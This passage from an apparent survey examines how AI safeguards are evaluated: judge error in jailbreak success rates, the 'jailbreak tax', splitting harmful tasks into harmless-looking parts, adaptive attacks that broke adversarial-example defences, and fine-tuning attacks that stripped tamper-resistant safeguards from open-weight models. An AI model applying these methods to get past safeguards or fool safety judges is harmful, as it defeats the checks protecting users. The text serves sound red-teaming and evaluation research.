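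Repeated attempts add up the judge's mistakes along with the model's. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of only 1% will wrongly count 39.5% of goals as successes if it sees 50 answers to each, even if every answer is harmless:

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

With the 5% judge from the example, a perfectly safe chatbot would show a 92% attack success rate after 50 attempts per request. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. In practice, it may repeat the same mistake on the same few requests, in which case the rate grows more slowly with more attempts. Either way, a tester can't correct a best-of-50 rate with error rates measured on single answers. People have to label the answers that the full procedure counts as successes.

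### Compliance and usefulness

For some requests, such as one for a threatening letter, the harm lies entirely in the model's compliance, so no further test is needed. Instructions for making a weapon also have to be correct, and a model can comply with a request for them but give an answer that helps nobody.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this when many papers were reporting success rates near 100%. One earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and gave an example that seemed to show the start of bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives.

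"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" introduces a set of 313 forbidden requests with checkable answers, and a judge that gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. To test the judge, the paper compares its scores for 1,361 answers with the median of five people's ratings of each answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge scored answers 0.01 too high on average, while a keyword rule scored them 0.48 too high and a content filter from OpenAI 0.16 too low.

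Most of the 37 jailbreaks they then tested scored far lower than the original papers had claimed. To find out why, they gave the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered anyway. The jailbreaks that were best at getting past other models' refusals tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin. The same happened when they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. Some attacks evidently make a model's answers worse as they get past its safeguards.

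The models still weren't safe, because an attacker who used the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model. Some of that score may be accumulated judge error, since the same judge picked the best jailbreaks and scored them. An answer can also be "specific and convincing" without being correct, so a wrong recipe could get full marks.

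Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the need to rate harmful answers at all. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, where the right answer is known, and then attacked the refusals. Some models got an instruction to refuse, and others got extra training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safeguards would object. They define the tax as the share of accuracy lost:

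tax = (accuracy without the safeguard − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy without the safeguard.

The second accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so that an attack isn't penalised twice for failing to get past the refusal.

Some of the eight attacks barely reduced accuracy. The worst, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, cut a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school maths by up to 91%, from 94% of problems right to about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, with accuracy falling by up to 26%. Across attacks, the success rate didn't predict how much accuracy fell.

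Anthropic's own researchers have since undermined the argument that jailbroken answers are usually poor, which a developer could once have supported with these results. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking time lost only 7.7%. Losses were larger on questions that need reasoning. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. This automated attack got between 92% and 100% of a small set of harmful requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

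Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability when they compared Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain the difference, because 19 of the 28 in the Anthropic study put the request into some kind of code, and stronger models are better at decoding. Both studies use harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and results may differ on long practical tasks. In a preliminary test on such tasks, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe, and their advice is more credible because it goes against their employer's interest.

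### Judges under attack

Developers of automated judges usually report high agreement with human raters. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether that agreement holds for answers produced by attacks. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models and collected 6,642 human labels. On a set of answers that was half harmful and half harmless, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of the answers that a Llama model gave to plain requests, although Souly and colleagues had found almost no bias in its scores.

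The two results conflict less than they seem to. People labelled only the answers that a first automated judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had flagged. This excluded the plain refusals, which are most of what attacks produce and which any judge gets right. The near-chance figure therefore applies to the hard cases, and a judge's accuracy over a whole test would be much higher. But the hard cases determine a reported success rate, and the sample leaves out any harmful answers that the first judge missed.

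Attacks that make many attempts and keep the best result gained most from judges' mistakes. One such attack, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, ranked first in one comparison. It fell to last when the researchers multiplied each success rate by the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful. The size of such corrections is uncertain because the paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply.

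Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. On some requests, almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict, presumably because they share the same weaknesses. Waiting for several flagged answers to a request before counting it as broken worked better. The researchers also offer a set of 41 requests on which judges average 70% accuracy. This set makes measurement easier but leaves out the requests that are hard to judge, some of which may matter most.

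None of the five attacks were designed to fool the judge, but judges also do badly when someone tries to. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 ways of manipulating language-model judges, along with 8 defences, and found that many of the manipulations worked consistently across tasks and models.

### Harm spread over several answers

The judge described so far looks at one answer at a time, but an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes this attack, which may produce no objectionable output, from an ordinary jailbreak, which has to make the model produce something objectionable that an output filter could catch.

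*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into about six parts. To check that the parts looked harmless, the researchers showed each one to three safety classifiers without the original task or the other parts. A judge who scored each answer separately like this could record six harmless answers and no successes, even if the attacker had completed the task.

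The correction formula won't reveal this error, because the judge's sensitivity is measured on single labelled answers, and human raters who see one part at a time would also label each part harmless. The judge has to see everything the attacker obtained, across conversations and perhaps across accounts.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting a task into more parts improved accuracy on questions that the target model refused, but that splitting made results worse on questions the model would have answered directly. A judge who counts every contributing fragment as a successful attack would also have to count help with ordinary chemistry homework. The fair test is whether the assembled result achieves the harmful goal, and how much of it the attacker could have found elsewhere.

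### What a judge has to show first

Before relying on a judge, both sides need to agree in writing whether success means compliance or useful help. Then people should label a separate random sample of the disputed answers for each model and each attack. A judge's accuracy on somebody else's benchmark isn't enough, as the HarmBench classifier's results show.

The sample has to include both answers the judge flagged and answers it cleared. The flagged ones show how far false positives inflate the success rate, and the cleared ones show what the judge missed. Ruling out misses takes a large sample. If raters check 300 cleared answers and find nothing harmful, the true share of harmful answers among those cleared could still be about 1%. Labelling answers to ordinary requests can be cheap, though. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 to have five raters label each of 1,361 answers. They could use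 non-specialists because they had chosen requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. Rating answers about pathogens takes experts, and few people should see those answers.

Both sides should supply raters, who shouldn't know which model or attack produced an answer or what the automated judge decided. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording whether raters knew the model and the attack, and how they resolved disagreements. Blinding stops a developer's staff from judging their own product leniently, though it won't be perfect, because an answer in code reveals the kind of attack. The automated judge's version and exact instructions should then stay fixed, and a different judge should have guided the attack. Otherwise the attack may be tuned to whatever the scoring judge rates as a success.

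If the two groups of raters still disagree about a tenth of the answers after reading the same definition, a better automated judge can't fix that, because the groups disagree about what counts as harm. They can publish the success rate under each interpretation of harm.

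## Does a safeguard have to withstand attacks designed against it?

Researchers who study adversarial examples seldom argue about how to judge a claimed failure, because a program can check it. They have still disagreed since 2016 about whether particular defences work, and the disagreement usually concerns how well the tester adapted the attack to the defence.

### What the attacker is trying to solve

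The attacker starts with an image x whose correct label is y, and may add an alteration δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε. The loss L measures how badly the classifier f does on an image. The attacker looks for

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted δ. Images that it gets wrong without any attack also count against it. If a classifier labels 90% of images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 63%, attackers can spoil 27 of every 90 images it used to get right, which is an attack success rate of 30%.

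Nobody can try every δ, because even a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and each can take up to 17 settings at the usual limit ε of 8 steps on a scale of 255. Testers therefore search, usually with projected gradient descent. The gradient shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. The program moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change larger than ε, and repeats, sometimes thousands of times.

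A failed search doesn't prove that there was nothing to find. As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain, attacks give an upper bound on robustness and only a proof gives a lower one:

proven accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best attack so far.

Developers nearly always publish the figure on the right, and a better attack can only lower it.

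### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported a way of retraining a classifier that cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. The developer trains one network, then uses its output probabilities (such as 80% a seven, 20% a one) as labels for training a second. During training, both networks divide their class scores by a constant T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The finished network skips this division.

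Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, worked out why the attack had failed. Training at T = 100 had made the scores roughly a hundred times larger, and the step that turns scores into probabilities uses exponentials. If the right class leads by 5 points, the runner-up's probability is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the right class's. If it leads by 500, the ratio is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient of the network's output becomes zero too. They divided the scores by T again while attacking and made two other small changes. On handwritten digits, the attack then succeeded 96.4% of the time, up from 0.45%. It succeeded 86% of the time on a network without distillation, although they admit that this comparison isn't quite fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

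That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that a well-known attack succeeded 88% of the time on an ordinary network but less than 1.5% of the time on a distilled one. But that attack takes a single step along the gradient, and they didn't test the modified attack. Both sides' numbers were probably correct, since the network did resist the older attacks. By August, Carlini and Wagner had reached 100% success under three measures of distance. Members of the original team later revised the method to get around the masking, according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022).

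### How a defence hides its gradient

Distillation turned out to be an early case of a common problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defence would withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none provided a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which means their design left the attacker without a usable gradient. The three researchers defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

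Thermometer encoding shows how this happens. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The attacker's program calculates what would happen if the pixel became very slightly brighter, say 0.661. The digits stay the same, so the classifier's output does too, and the gradient is zero. The gradient is zero for almost every pixel, so the program can't use it to decide how to change the image. Adversarial images still exist, because a pixel at 0.68 can reach 0.71 within the usual limit, which switches on a seventh digit, and enough of these switches change the label.

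The designers knew that a plain gradient search would fail, so they wrote a substitute attack, which left the classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the real encoding to calculate the classifier's answer but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were smooth instead of stepped, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

Randomness can also make a gradient unreliable. If the defence resizes each image at random, the best direction for one size may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence passes the image through a very long chain of calculations, the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow without limit, but the attacker can calculate it from a simple approximation of the chain instead.

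A reader can often spot these problems in a paper's own results:

- An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. At ε = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
- More steps should not help the defender. If a hundred-step attack does worse than a one-step attack, the longer search has got stuck. Raising ε shouldn't help the defender either.
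- An attacker with less access should not do better than one with more, because anyone with full access can ignore the extra information. A version of thermometer encoding failed this check. It kept 80% accuracy against its designers' full-access attack, but only 67% against images prepared on a different model.

These checks can reveal a bad test, but passing them doesn't show that a defence works.

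The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, which looks for network settings θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

The developer keeps attacking the network during training and teaches it the right labels for the altered images. The better known of the two, by Madry and colleagues, still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

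### Thirteen more defences

Developers responded to the criticism, and the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them using only known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

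One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately breaks the gradient by keeping only the largest values in each layer, so that tiny changes to the image make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image and followed the average. Another defence used so much randomness that it mislabelled an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, and an attacker could resubmit the image until that happened. A third, which added noise to images to detect altered ones, showed no clear warning signs in its published results, but its detection rate still fell from 71.4% to zero.

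The table gives some of the claimed and re-measured figures. The k-Winners-Take-All results come from Tramèr and colleagues and the others from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, as claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
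| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Adversarial training worked less well when combined with either thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All than it did alone. The network had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

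Twelve of the thirteen teams accepted the results, and the other didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues had offered each team their code or a set of altered images to run through its own classifier. They claimed only that nobody had yet tested the underlying ideas well enough to know whether they were worthless.

### Sabre: four versions in a month

A dispute in 2024 was less friendly. It concerned Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters noise out of an input before classifying it. Diallo and Patras published Sabre at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference, and claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it only 11% of the time, down from 29% against earlier defences.

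Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noticed that some of the published figures for Sabre were impossible. Its reported accuracy was 92.66% at ε = 0.5, where the grey-square attack should reduce any classifier to guessing. On recordings of spoken commands, its reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under one. He traced the problem to a wrapper in the test code that replaced the filter's gradient with a crude estimate. That technique is meant for components with no usable gradient, but this filter had one. When he removed the wrapper by changing one line, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

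The developers accepted that result and changed the code so Sabre rounded its inputs first. They said rounding had always been part of the defence, but they had left it out of the paper because it was a minor detail. The new rounding function had a gradient that pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini corrected for this and again got 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This time he used a model he had trained himself, because the developers hadn't supplied one. He published on 6 May.

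Later that month the developers released a third version, which differed by about 300 lines and included a trained model. It appeared to have 90% accuracy, but Carlini reduced this to 0% the same day by ignoring the rounding during the search. On 4 June they released a fourth version, which they described as the code behind the original experiments. It had no rounding, which contradicted what they had told him. The standard attack also raised this version's accuracy to 100%, whereas the paper had reported 93%. When Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

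Most of this account, including the private correspondence, comes from Carlini. But he prints the developers' full reply to an early draft, which shows that they, unlike him, took "adaptive attack" to mean choosing, for each input, whichever of several attacks works best. That is good practice in itself. If one attack succeeds on four of ten images and another succeeds on four others, accuracy is 60% under either attack alone but 20% under both together. The developers considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre to be outside the scope of their paper.

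A developer can limit the claim to stopping a fixed list of attacks, though Carlini remarks that hundreds of papers already achieve this. The Sabre paper claimed more, describing its defence as "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks". The developers also replied that the grey-square argument was sound in theory but didn't guarantee that any attack method would find such a change. That isn't a good answer, because painting the image grey is itself the attack, so the attacker doesn't have to find anything.

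### Ensemble Everything Everywhere: when the attackers made the mistake

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's middle layers often still indicate a dog. Their classifier processes each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise and shifts, and combines the predictions of many layers by a rule that limits the effect of any extreme one. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. With light adversarial training, these rose to 78% and 51%. They also found that attacks on the model produced recognisable pictures of the wrong class instead of meaningless noise, which seemed to suggest that the robustness was real.

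In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr replied with *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), reporting that their attack had reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Fort couldn't reproduce this result and explained why in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the change to 8/255 measured from the previous round's result, not from the original image. The change had reached about 30/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. A change of 160/255 is more than enough to turn any image into a plain grey square, which no classifier could identify, so success at that size isn't evidence of a weakness in this particular defence. Zhang agreed with the diagnosis on 10 December, and Tramèr apologised publicly two days later.

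A corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* reports that accuracy falls from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort got a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, but he used a considerably stronger model than the public demonstration the attackers tested, so the two results don't conflict. Fort calls the remaining robustness non-trivial, which seems fair because an undefended classifier has practically none, but it is less than half of what the original paper reported. The attackers published a wrong number but were mostly right about the defence. Checking the distance between each final image and its original would have caught their error before publication.

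Fort also questions how the success of an attack is judged. At a lecture in Lausanne he showed the audience two successfully altered images with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose the same wrong label as the model, seeing a road where the original showed a house. If people see a road too, the classifier has arguably made no mistake. Two small images and a short list of labels are thin evidence, but he is right that the benchmarks assume, without testing, that an 8/255 change never alters what a picture shows.

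### Where robust accuracy stands

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit has risen from 47% in 2018 to a little over 70%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparison implies a record of about 73% in 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 43.21% to 70.69% for ten models on the public leaderboard RobustBench. The models in *VanillaBench* (2026) have 27% to 64% robust accuracy and label 82% to 94% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.44% for an undefended classifier. On CIFAR-100, their robust accuracy is between 16% and 54%.

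After a decade of work, changes that people can barely see still defeat the best of these classifiers on more than a quarter of the images. The true share may be higher, because RobustBench tests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that its designers regard as a complement to adaptive attacks, not a replacement.

### Is the all-knowing attacker realistic?

These re-evaluations gave the attacker the model's parameters, the defence's code and plenty of computing power. Defenders object that nobody attacking a hosted service has all three. The developers of the input transformations in the table believed that keeping the random choices secret was "particularly crucial" to a strong defence.

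The usual reply comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and replacing a leaked design is much harder than replacing a key. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner followed a similar rule. They assumed the attacker knew how a defence made its random choices but not which choices it would make. In their view, a compelling threat model must at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and send it queries.

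Carlini and Wagner call full access a "conservative and realistic assumption", because an attacker can query a hosted model, train a copy on its answers, and attack the copy. The evidence that this assumption is realistic is weaker than this suggests. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best attacks carried over from another model typically succeed less than half the time, so keeping the parameters secret protects some images. But they also point out that an attacker who sees only the model's final labels can do as well as one with the gradient, given enough queries. A service can limit such attacks by counting queries and blocking anyone who sends too many.

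Secrecy can therefore make an attack more expensive, and a developer can reasonably rely on it for a claim about resources. It doesn't remove the adversarial examples, so it can't support a high figure for robust accuracy. The same goes for effort. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is hard to dispute for seconds, but less convincing if the choice is between an afternoon and six months of expert work. (A later section asks whether laboratory breaks carry over to deployed systems, such as a car's camera looking at a stop sign.)

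A developer who wants secrecy to count as part of a safeguard should say so in advance. For example, others can test the claim "90% accuracy against an attacker who can send 1,000 queries and sees only the labels", and a break that used the model's parameters wouldn't refute it.

### What a proof settles

Certified defences avoid the argument about realistic attackers, because their proofs hold whoever the attacker is and whatever they know. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019, is a widely used method. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and takes the majority label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no alteration of total (Euclidean) length less than

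σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this gives about 1.16. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is roughly 5 steps out of 255 for each value, less than the usual allowance of 8. More noise would extend the guarantee but also make the images harder to classify. The system can only estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

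A certificate settles the existence claim within its limit. It does not cover larger changes or changes that are small by some other measure, such as a slight rotation. Cullen, Montague and colleagues add in *Position* that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may create a security risk if users expect too much from it.

### Why language models make this harder

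The same has happened with language-model defences. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve of them in work that appeared at USENIX Security 2026. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, whereas most of the originally reported success rates were near zero.

Testing these defences properly is also harder than testing an image classifier. Text can't be changed in tiny steps, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks. Harm also has no formal definition, so automated attacks optimise for a substitute, such as getting the model to begin its answer by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues observed in 2025 that people working by hand still found worse failures than automated methods did.

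That undermines the checks described above. If someone with only a chat window regularly beats a program with full access to the model, the program is a poor test, and its low success rate is weak evidence that a safeguard holds. Checking with an unlimited attack doesn't help either, because attacks on language models have no ε to remove. Automated attacks have improved since then, as Nasr and colleagues show, but a developer still can't run one standard search and treat the result as close to the worst case.

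Attackers may also be able to change an open-weight model itself. That would be pointless in image research, since anyone could retrain a classifier to give wrong labels. But an attacker who wants dangerous instructions from a language model doesn't care whether the altered model is still good at everything else.

Rando and colleagues also warn about circular tests. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it will score almost perfectly, because it blocks the answers the judge would have counted against it. They conclude that if researchers can't solve the precise problem of small changes to images, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

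Rando and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers disagree. Some think jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler to prevent than adversarial examples, because a model should never produce certain content, whereas a classifier has to choose the right label for every image. A chatbot can also refuse when in doubt, although one that refuses everything is useless. Others argue that a system with several layers of protection may be secure enough if it stops attacks with high probability, even if some get through. Rando and colleagues want researchers to say whether a paper is meant to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. They argue that a demonstration on a live product can be valuable without a formal definition of harm, but that scientific work should use problems defined precisely enough to measure progress.

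## How do chosen settings tilt the result?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples are usually enough to remove its refusal training. In 2024 several teams published safeguards designed to survive this. To test one, a tester must choose how many training steps the attacker gets, how large each step is (the learning rate), which examples to use and in what order, and which software to use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in many of these ways. Two testers who agree on the model, the attacker's goal and the judge can still get opposite results because they made these choices differently.

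A developer can get a low failure rate by stopping the attack early, running it only once or trying only weak attacks. An attack researcher can get a high one by testing a version the developer has since replaced, leaving out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), switching off a filter the real product always runs, or picking requests the model would have answered anyway. None of this has to be deliberate. For example, developers tend to improve a defence until it stops the attacks in their own test code.

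### The best of twenty settings

Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of an attack on the same 50 requests, and every setting has a true success rate of 10%. Each should succeed about 5 times, but chance spreads the results out. A single setting has a 12% chance of succeeding 8 or more times. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − 0.878²⁰ ≈ 0.93.

On average, the luckiest setting succeeds a little over 9 times in 50, so the researcher reports that the best attack works about 18% of the time. That setting is no better than the others, and on 50 new requests it would succeed about 10% of the time, because its higher score on the first 50 was luck.

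A developer who picked the least successful setting from the same results would report about 3%. Counting a request as broken if any of the 20 settings worked on it would give 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The right figure is 10% for an attacker who picks one setting blindly and 88% for one who can try all 20 and recognise a success, while neither 3% nor 18% is the right figure for any attacker.

These figures assume that the settings succeed or fail independently. If they tend to succeed on the same requests, the spread is smaller. Using more requests also reduces the spread. With 500 instead of 50, the luckiest setting would average about 12.5%.

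Real settings differ in quality, so the best score may not be due to luck alone. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested an attack that, without further training, suppresses a model's tendency to refuse. They ran it in 96 settings against SEAM, a safeguard designed to make a model useless if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

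| Source of requests | No attack | One random setting | One setting chosen on other requests | Any of 96 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 4% | 58% | 73% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 4% | 84% | 96% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 5% | 8% | 93% |

On BeaverTails, the researchers chose a setting using one group of requests and measured it on another, so luck in the first group can't explain the 58%. The attack depends heavily on its settings, and an attacker can find a good one by trying them out. The HarmBench row shows why the second group is necessary, since the setting that looked best on the first group reached only 8% on the second. Taking the best five settings instead of one raised the figure to 90%.

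### What RepNoise and TAR claimed

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced RepNoise in *Representation Noising*. The method retrains a model so that its internal response to harmful text looks like random noise. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unprotected model's average harmfulness rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74. With RepNoise it reached only 0.12 or 0.13. They warned that higher learning rates, more data or a thorough search of the settings could still defeat RepNoise, and that nobody should treat it as a comprehensive defence.

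Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made a stronger claim for their method, TAR. According to the abstract, adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail. The main test used multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%. An unprotected Llama 3 model scored 70.5%, while a model protected by TAR averaged 31.3% across up to 28 different attacks.

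### What happened when the settings changed

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested both safeguards on the models their developers had released. They mostly kept to attacks that the developers claimed the safeguards could withstand.

The RepNoise test code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the order), changing nothing else. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was about as harmful as one without RepNoise. They reproduced the published result with shuffling off, so Rosati and colleagues had reported their test correctly, but it covered only one ordering of the data. Rosati and colleagues had warned about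 higher learning rates, but this failure occurred at rates they had reported as safe.

TAR failed in the same way. Qi and colleagues repeated three of its developers' attacks five times each. Originally, two had failed completely and the third had raised the model's score to about 45%. Each attack now raised the score above 60% in its best run.

Picking the best of five runs differs from picking the luckiest of 20 settings because each run produces a different model, and an attacker can check which one answers well and keep it. The gain is also far too large to be luck in the scoring, since the test has more than a thousand questions.

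Other small changes also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training code with a widely used library, the attacks on both safeguards succeeded more consistently. They also found that TAR seemed to work mainly by making the first few training steps unstable. An attack with a different schedule of step sizes avoided this instability and recovered most of the model's score every time.

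Question format affected the result even without fine-tuning. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the bare questions, but above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers.

Averaging the results across the 28 attacks, as TAR's developers did, also made the safeguard look stronger. Twenty of the attacks were variations of one method on one dataset. Two used a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, and the developers had themselves found that it largely broke TAR. If 26 attacks left a model at 28% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be 30.6%, which looks like a success, although any attacker who read the full results would use one of the two.

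The choice of benchmarks can also affect the result. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by about ten percentage points on average. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests and found that a newer TAR model solved 4.8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 74.4% before TAR. The model also often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

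### The developers' reply

TAR's developers confirmed the main finding in a February 2025 revision and traced it partly to two faults of their own. One was that biology text the model was supposed to forget was mixed into the data meant to preserve its other abilities, which explained why the chat format raised its score. They retrained the model on clean data, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that the newer version no longer had this weakness.

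The other fault was that the data-shuffling software ignored the developers' random seeds and used its own. As a result, every data ordering in the tests had also occurred during TAR's training. Nobody had chosen this condition, which favoured TAR, and a reader of the paper could not have noticed it.

After fixing the shuffling, Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's protection varied at 1,000 steps but held at 500 in nearly all their attacks. They switched to 500 steps, ran 26 attacks three times each, and reported an average score of 35.2%. They also revised the abstract to claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands.

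The narrower claim fits the evidence much better. But the developers set the 500-step limit after learning that the safeguard was unreliable at 1,000. Their list of 26 attacks also doesn't include the schedule that had worked best for Qi and colleagues, so the revised paper doesn't show whether TAR would survive 500 steps of an attack using that schedule.

The dispute over RepNoise is less settled. Rosati and colleagues reported that it could withstand fine-tuning on harmless data, but Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely undid its protection. Tamirisa and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, also found no benefit from RepNoise. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded on 74.5% of requests against a RepNoise model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training, although the two models were different versions of Llama.

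### What later tests have found

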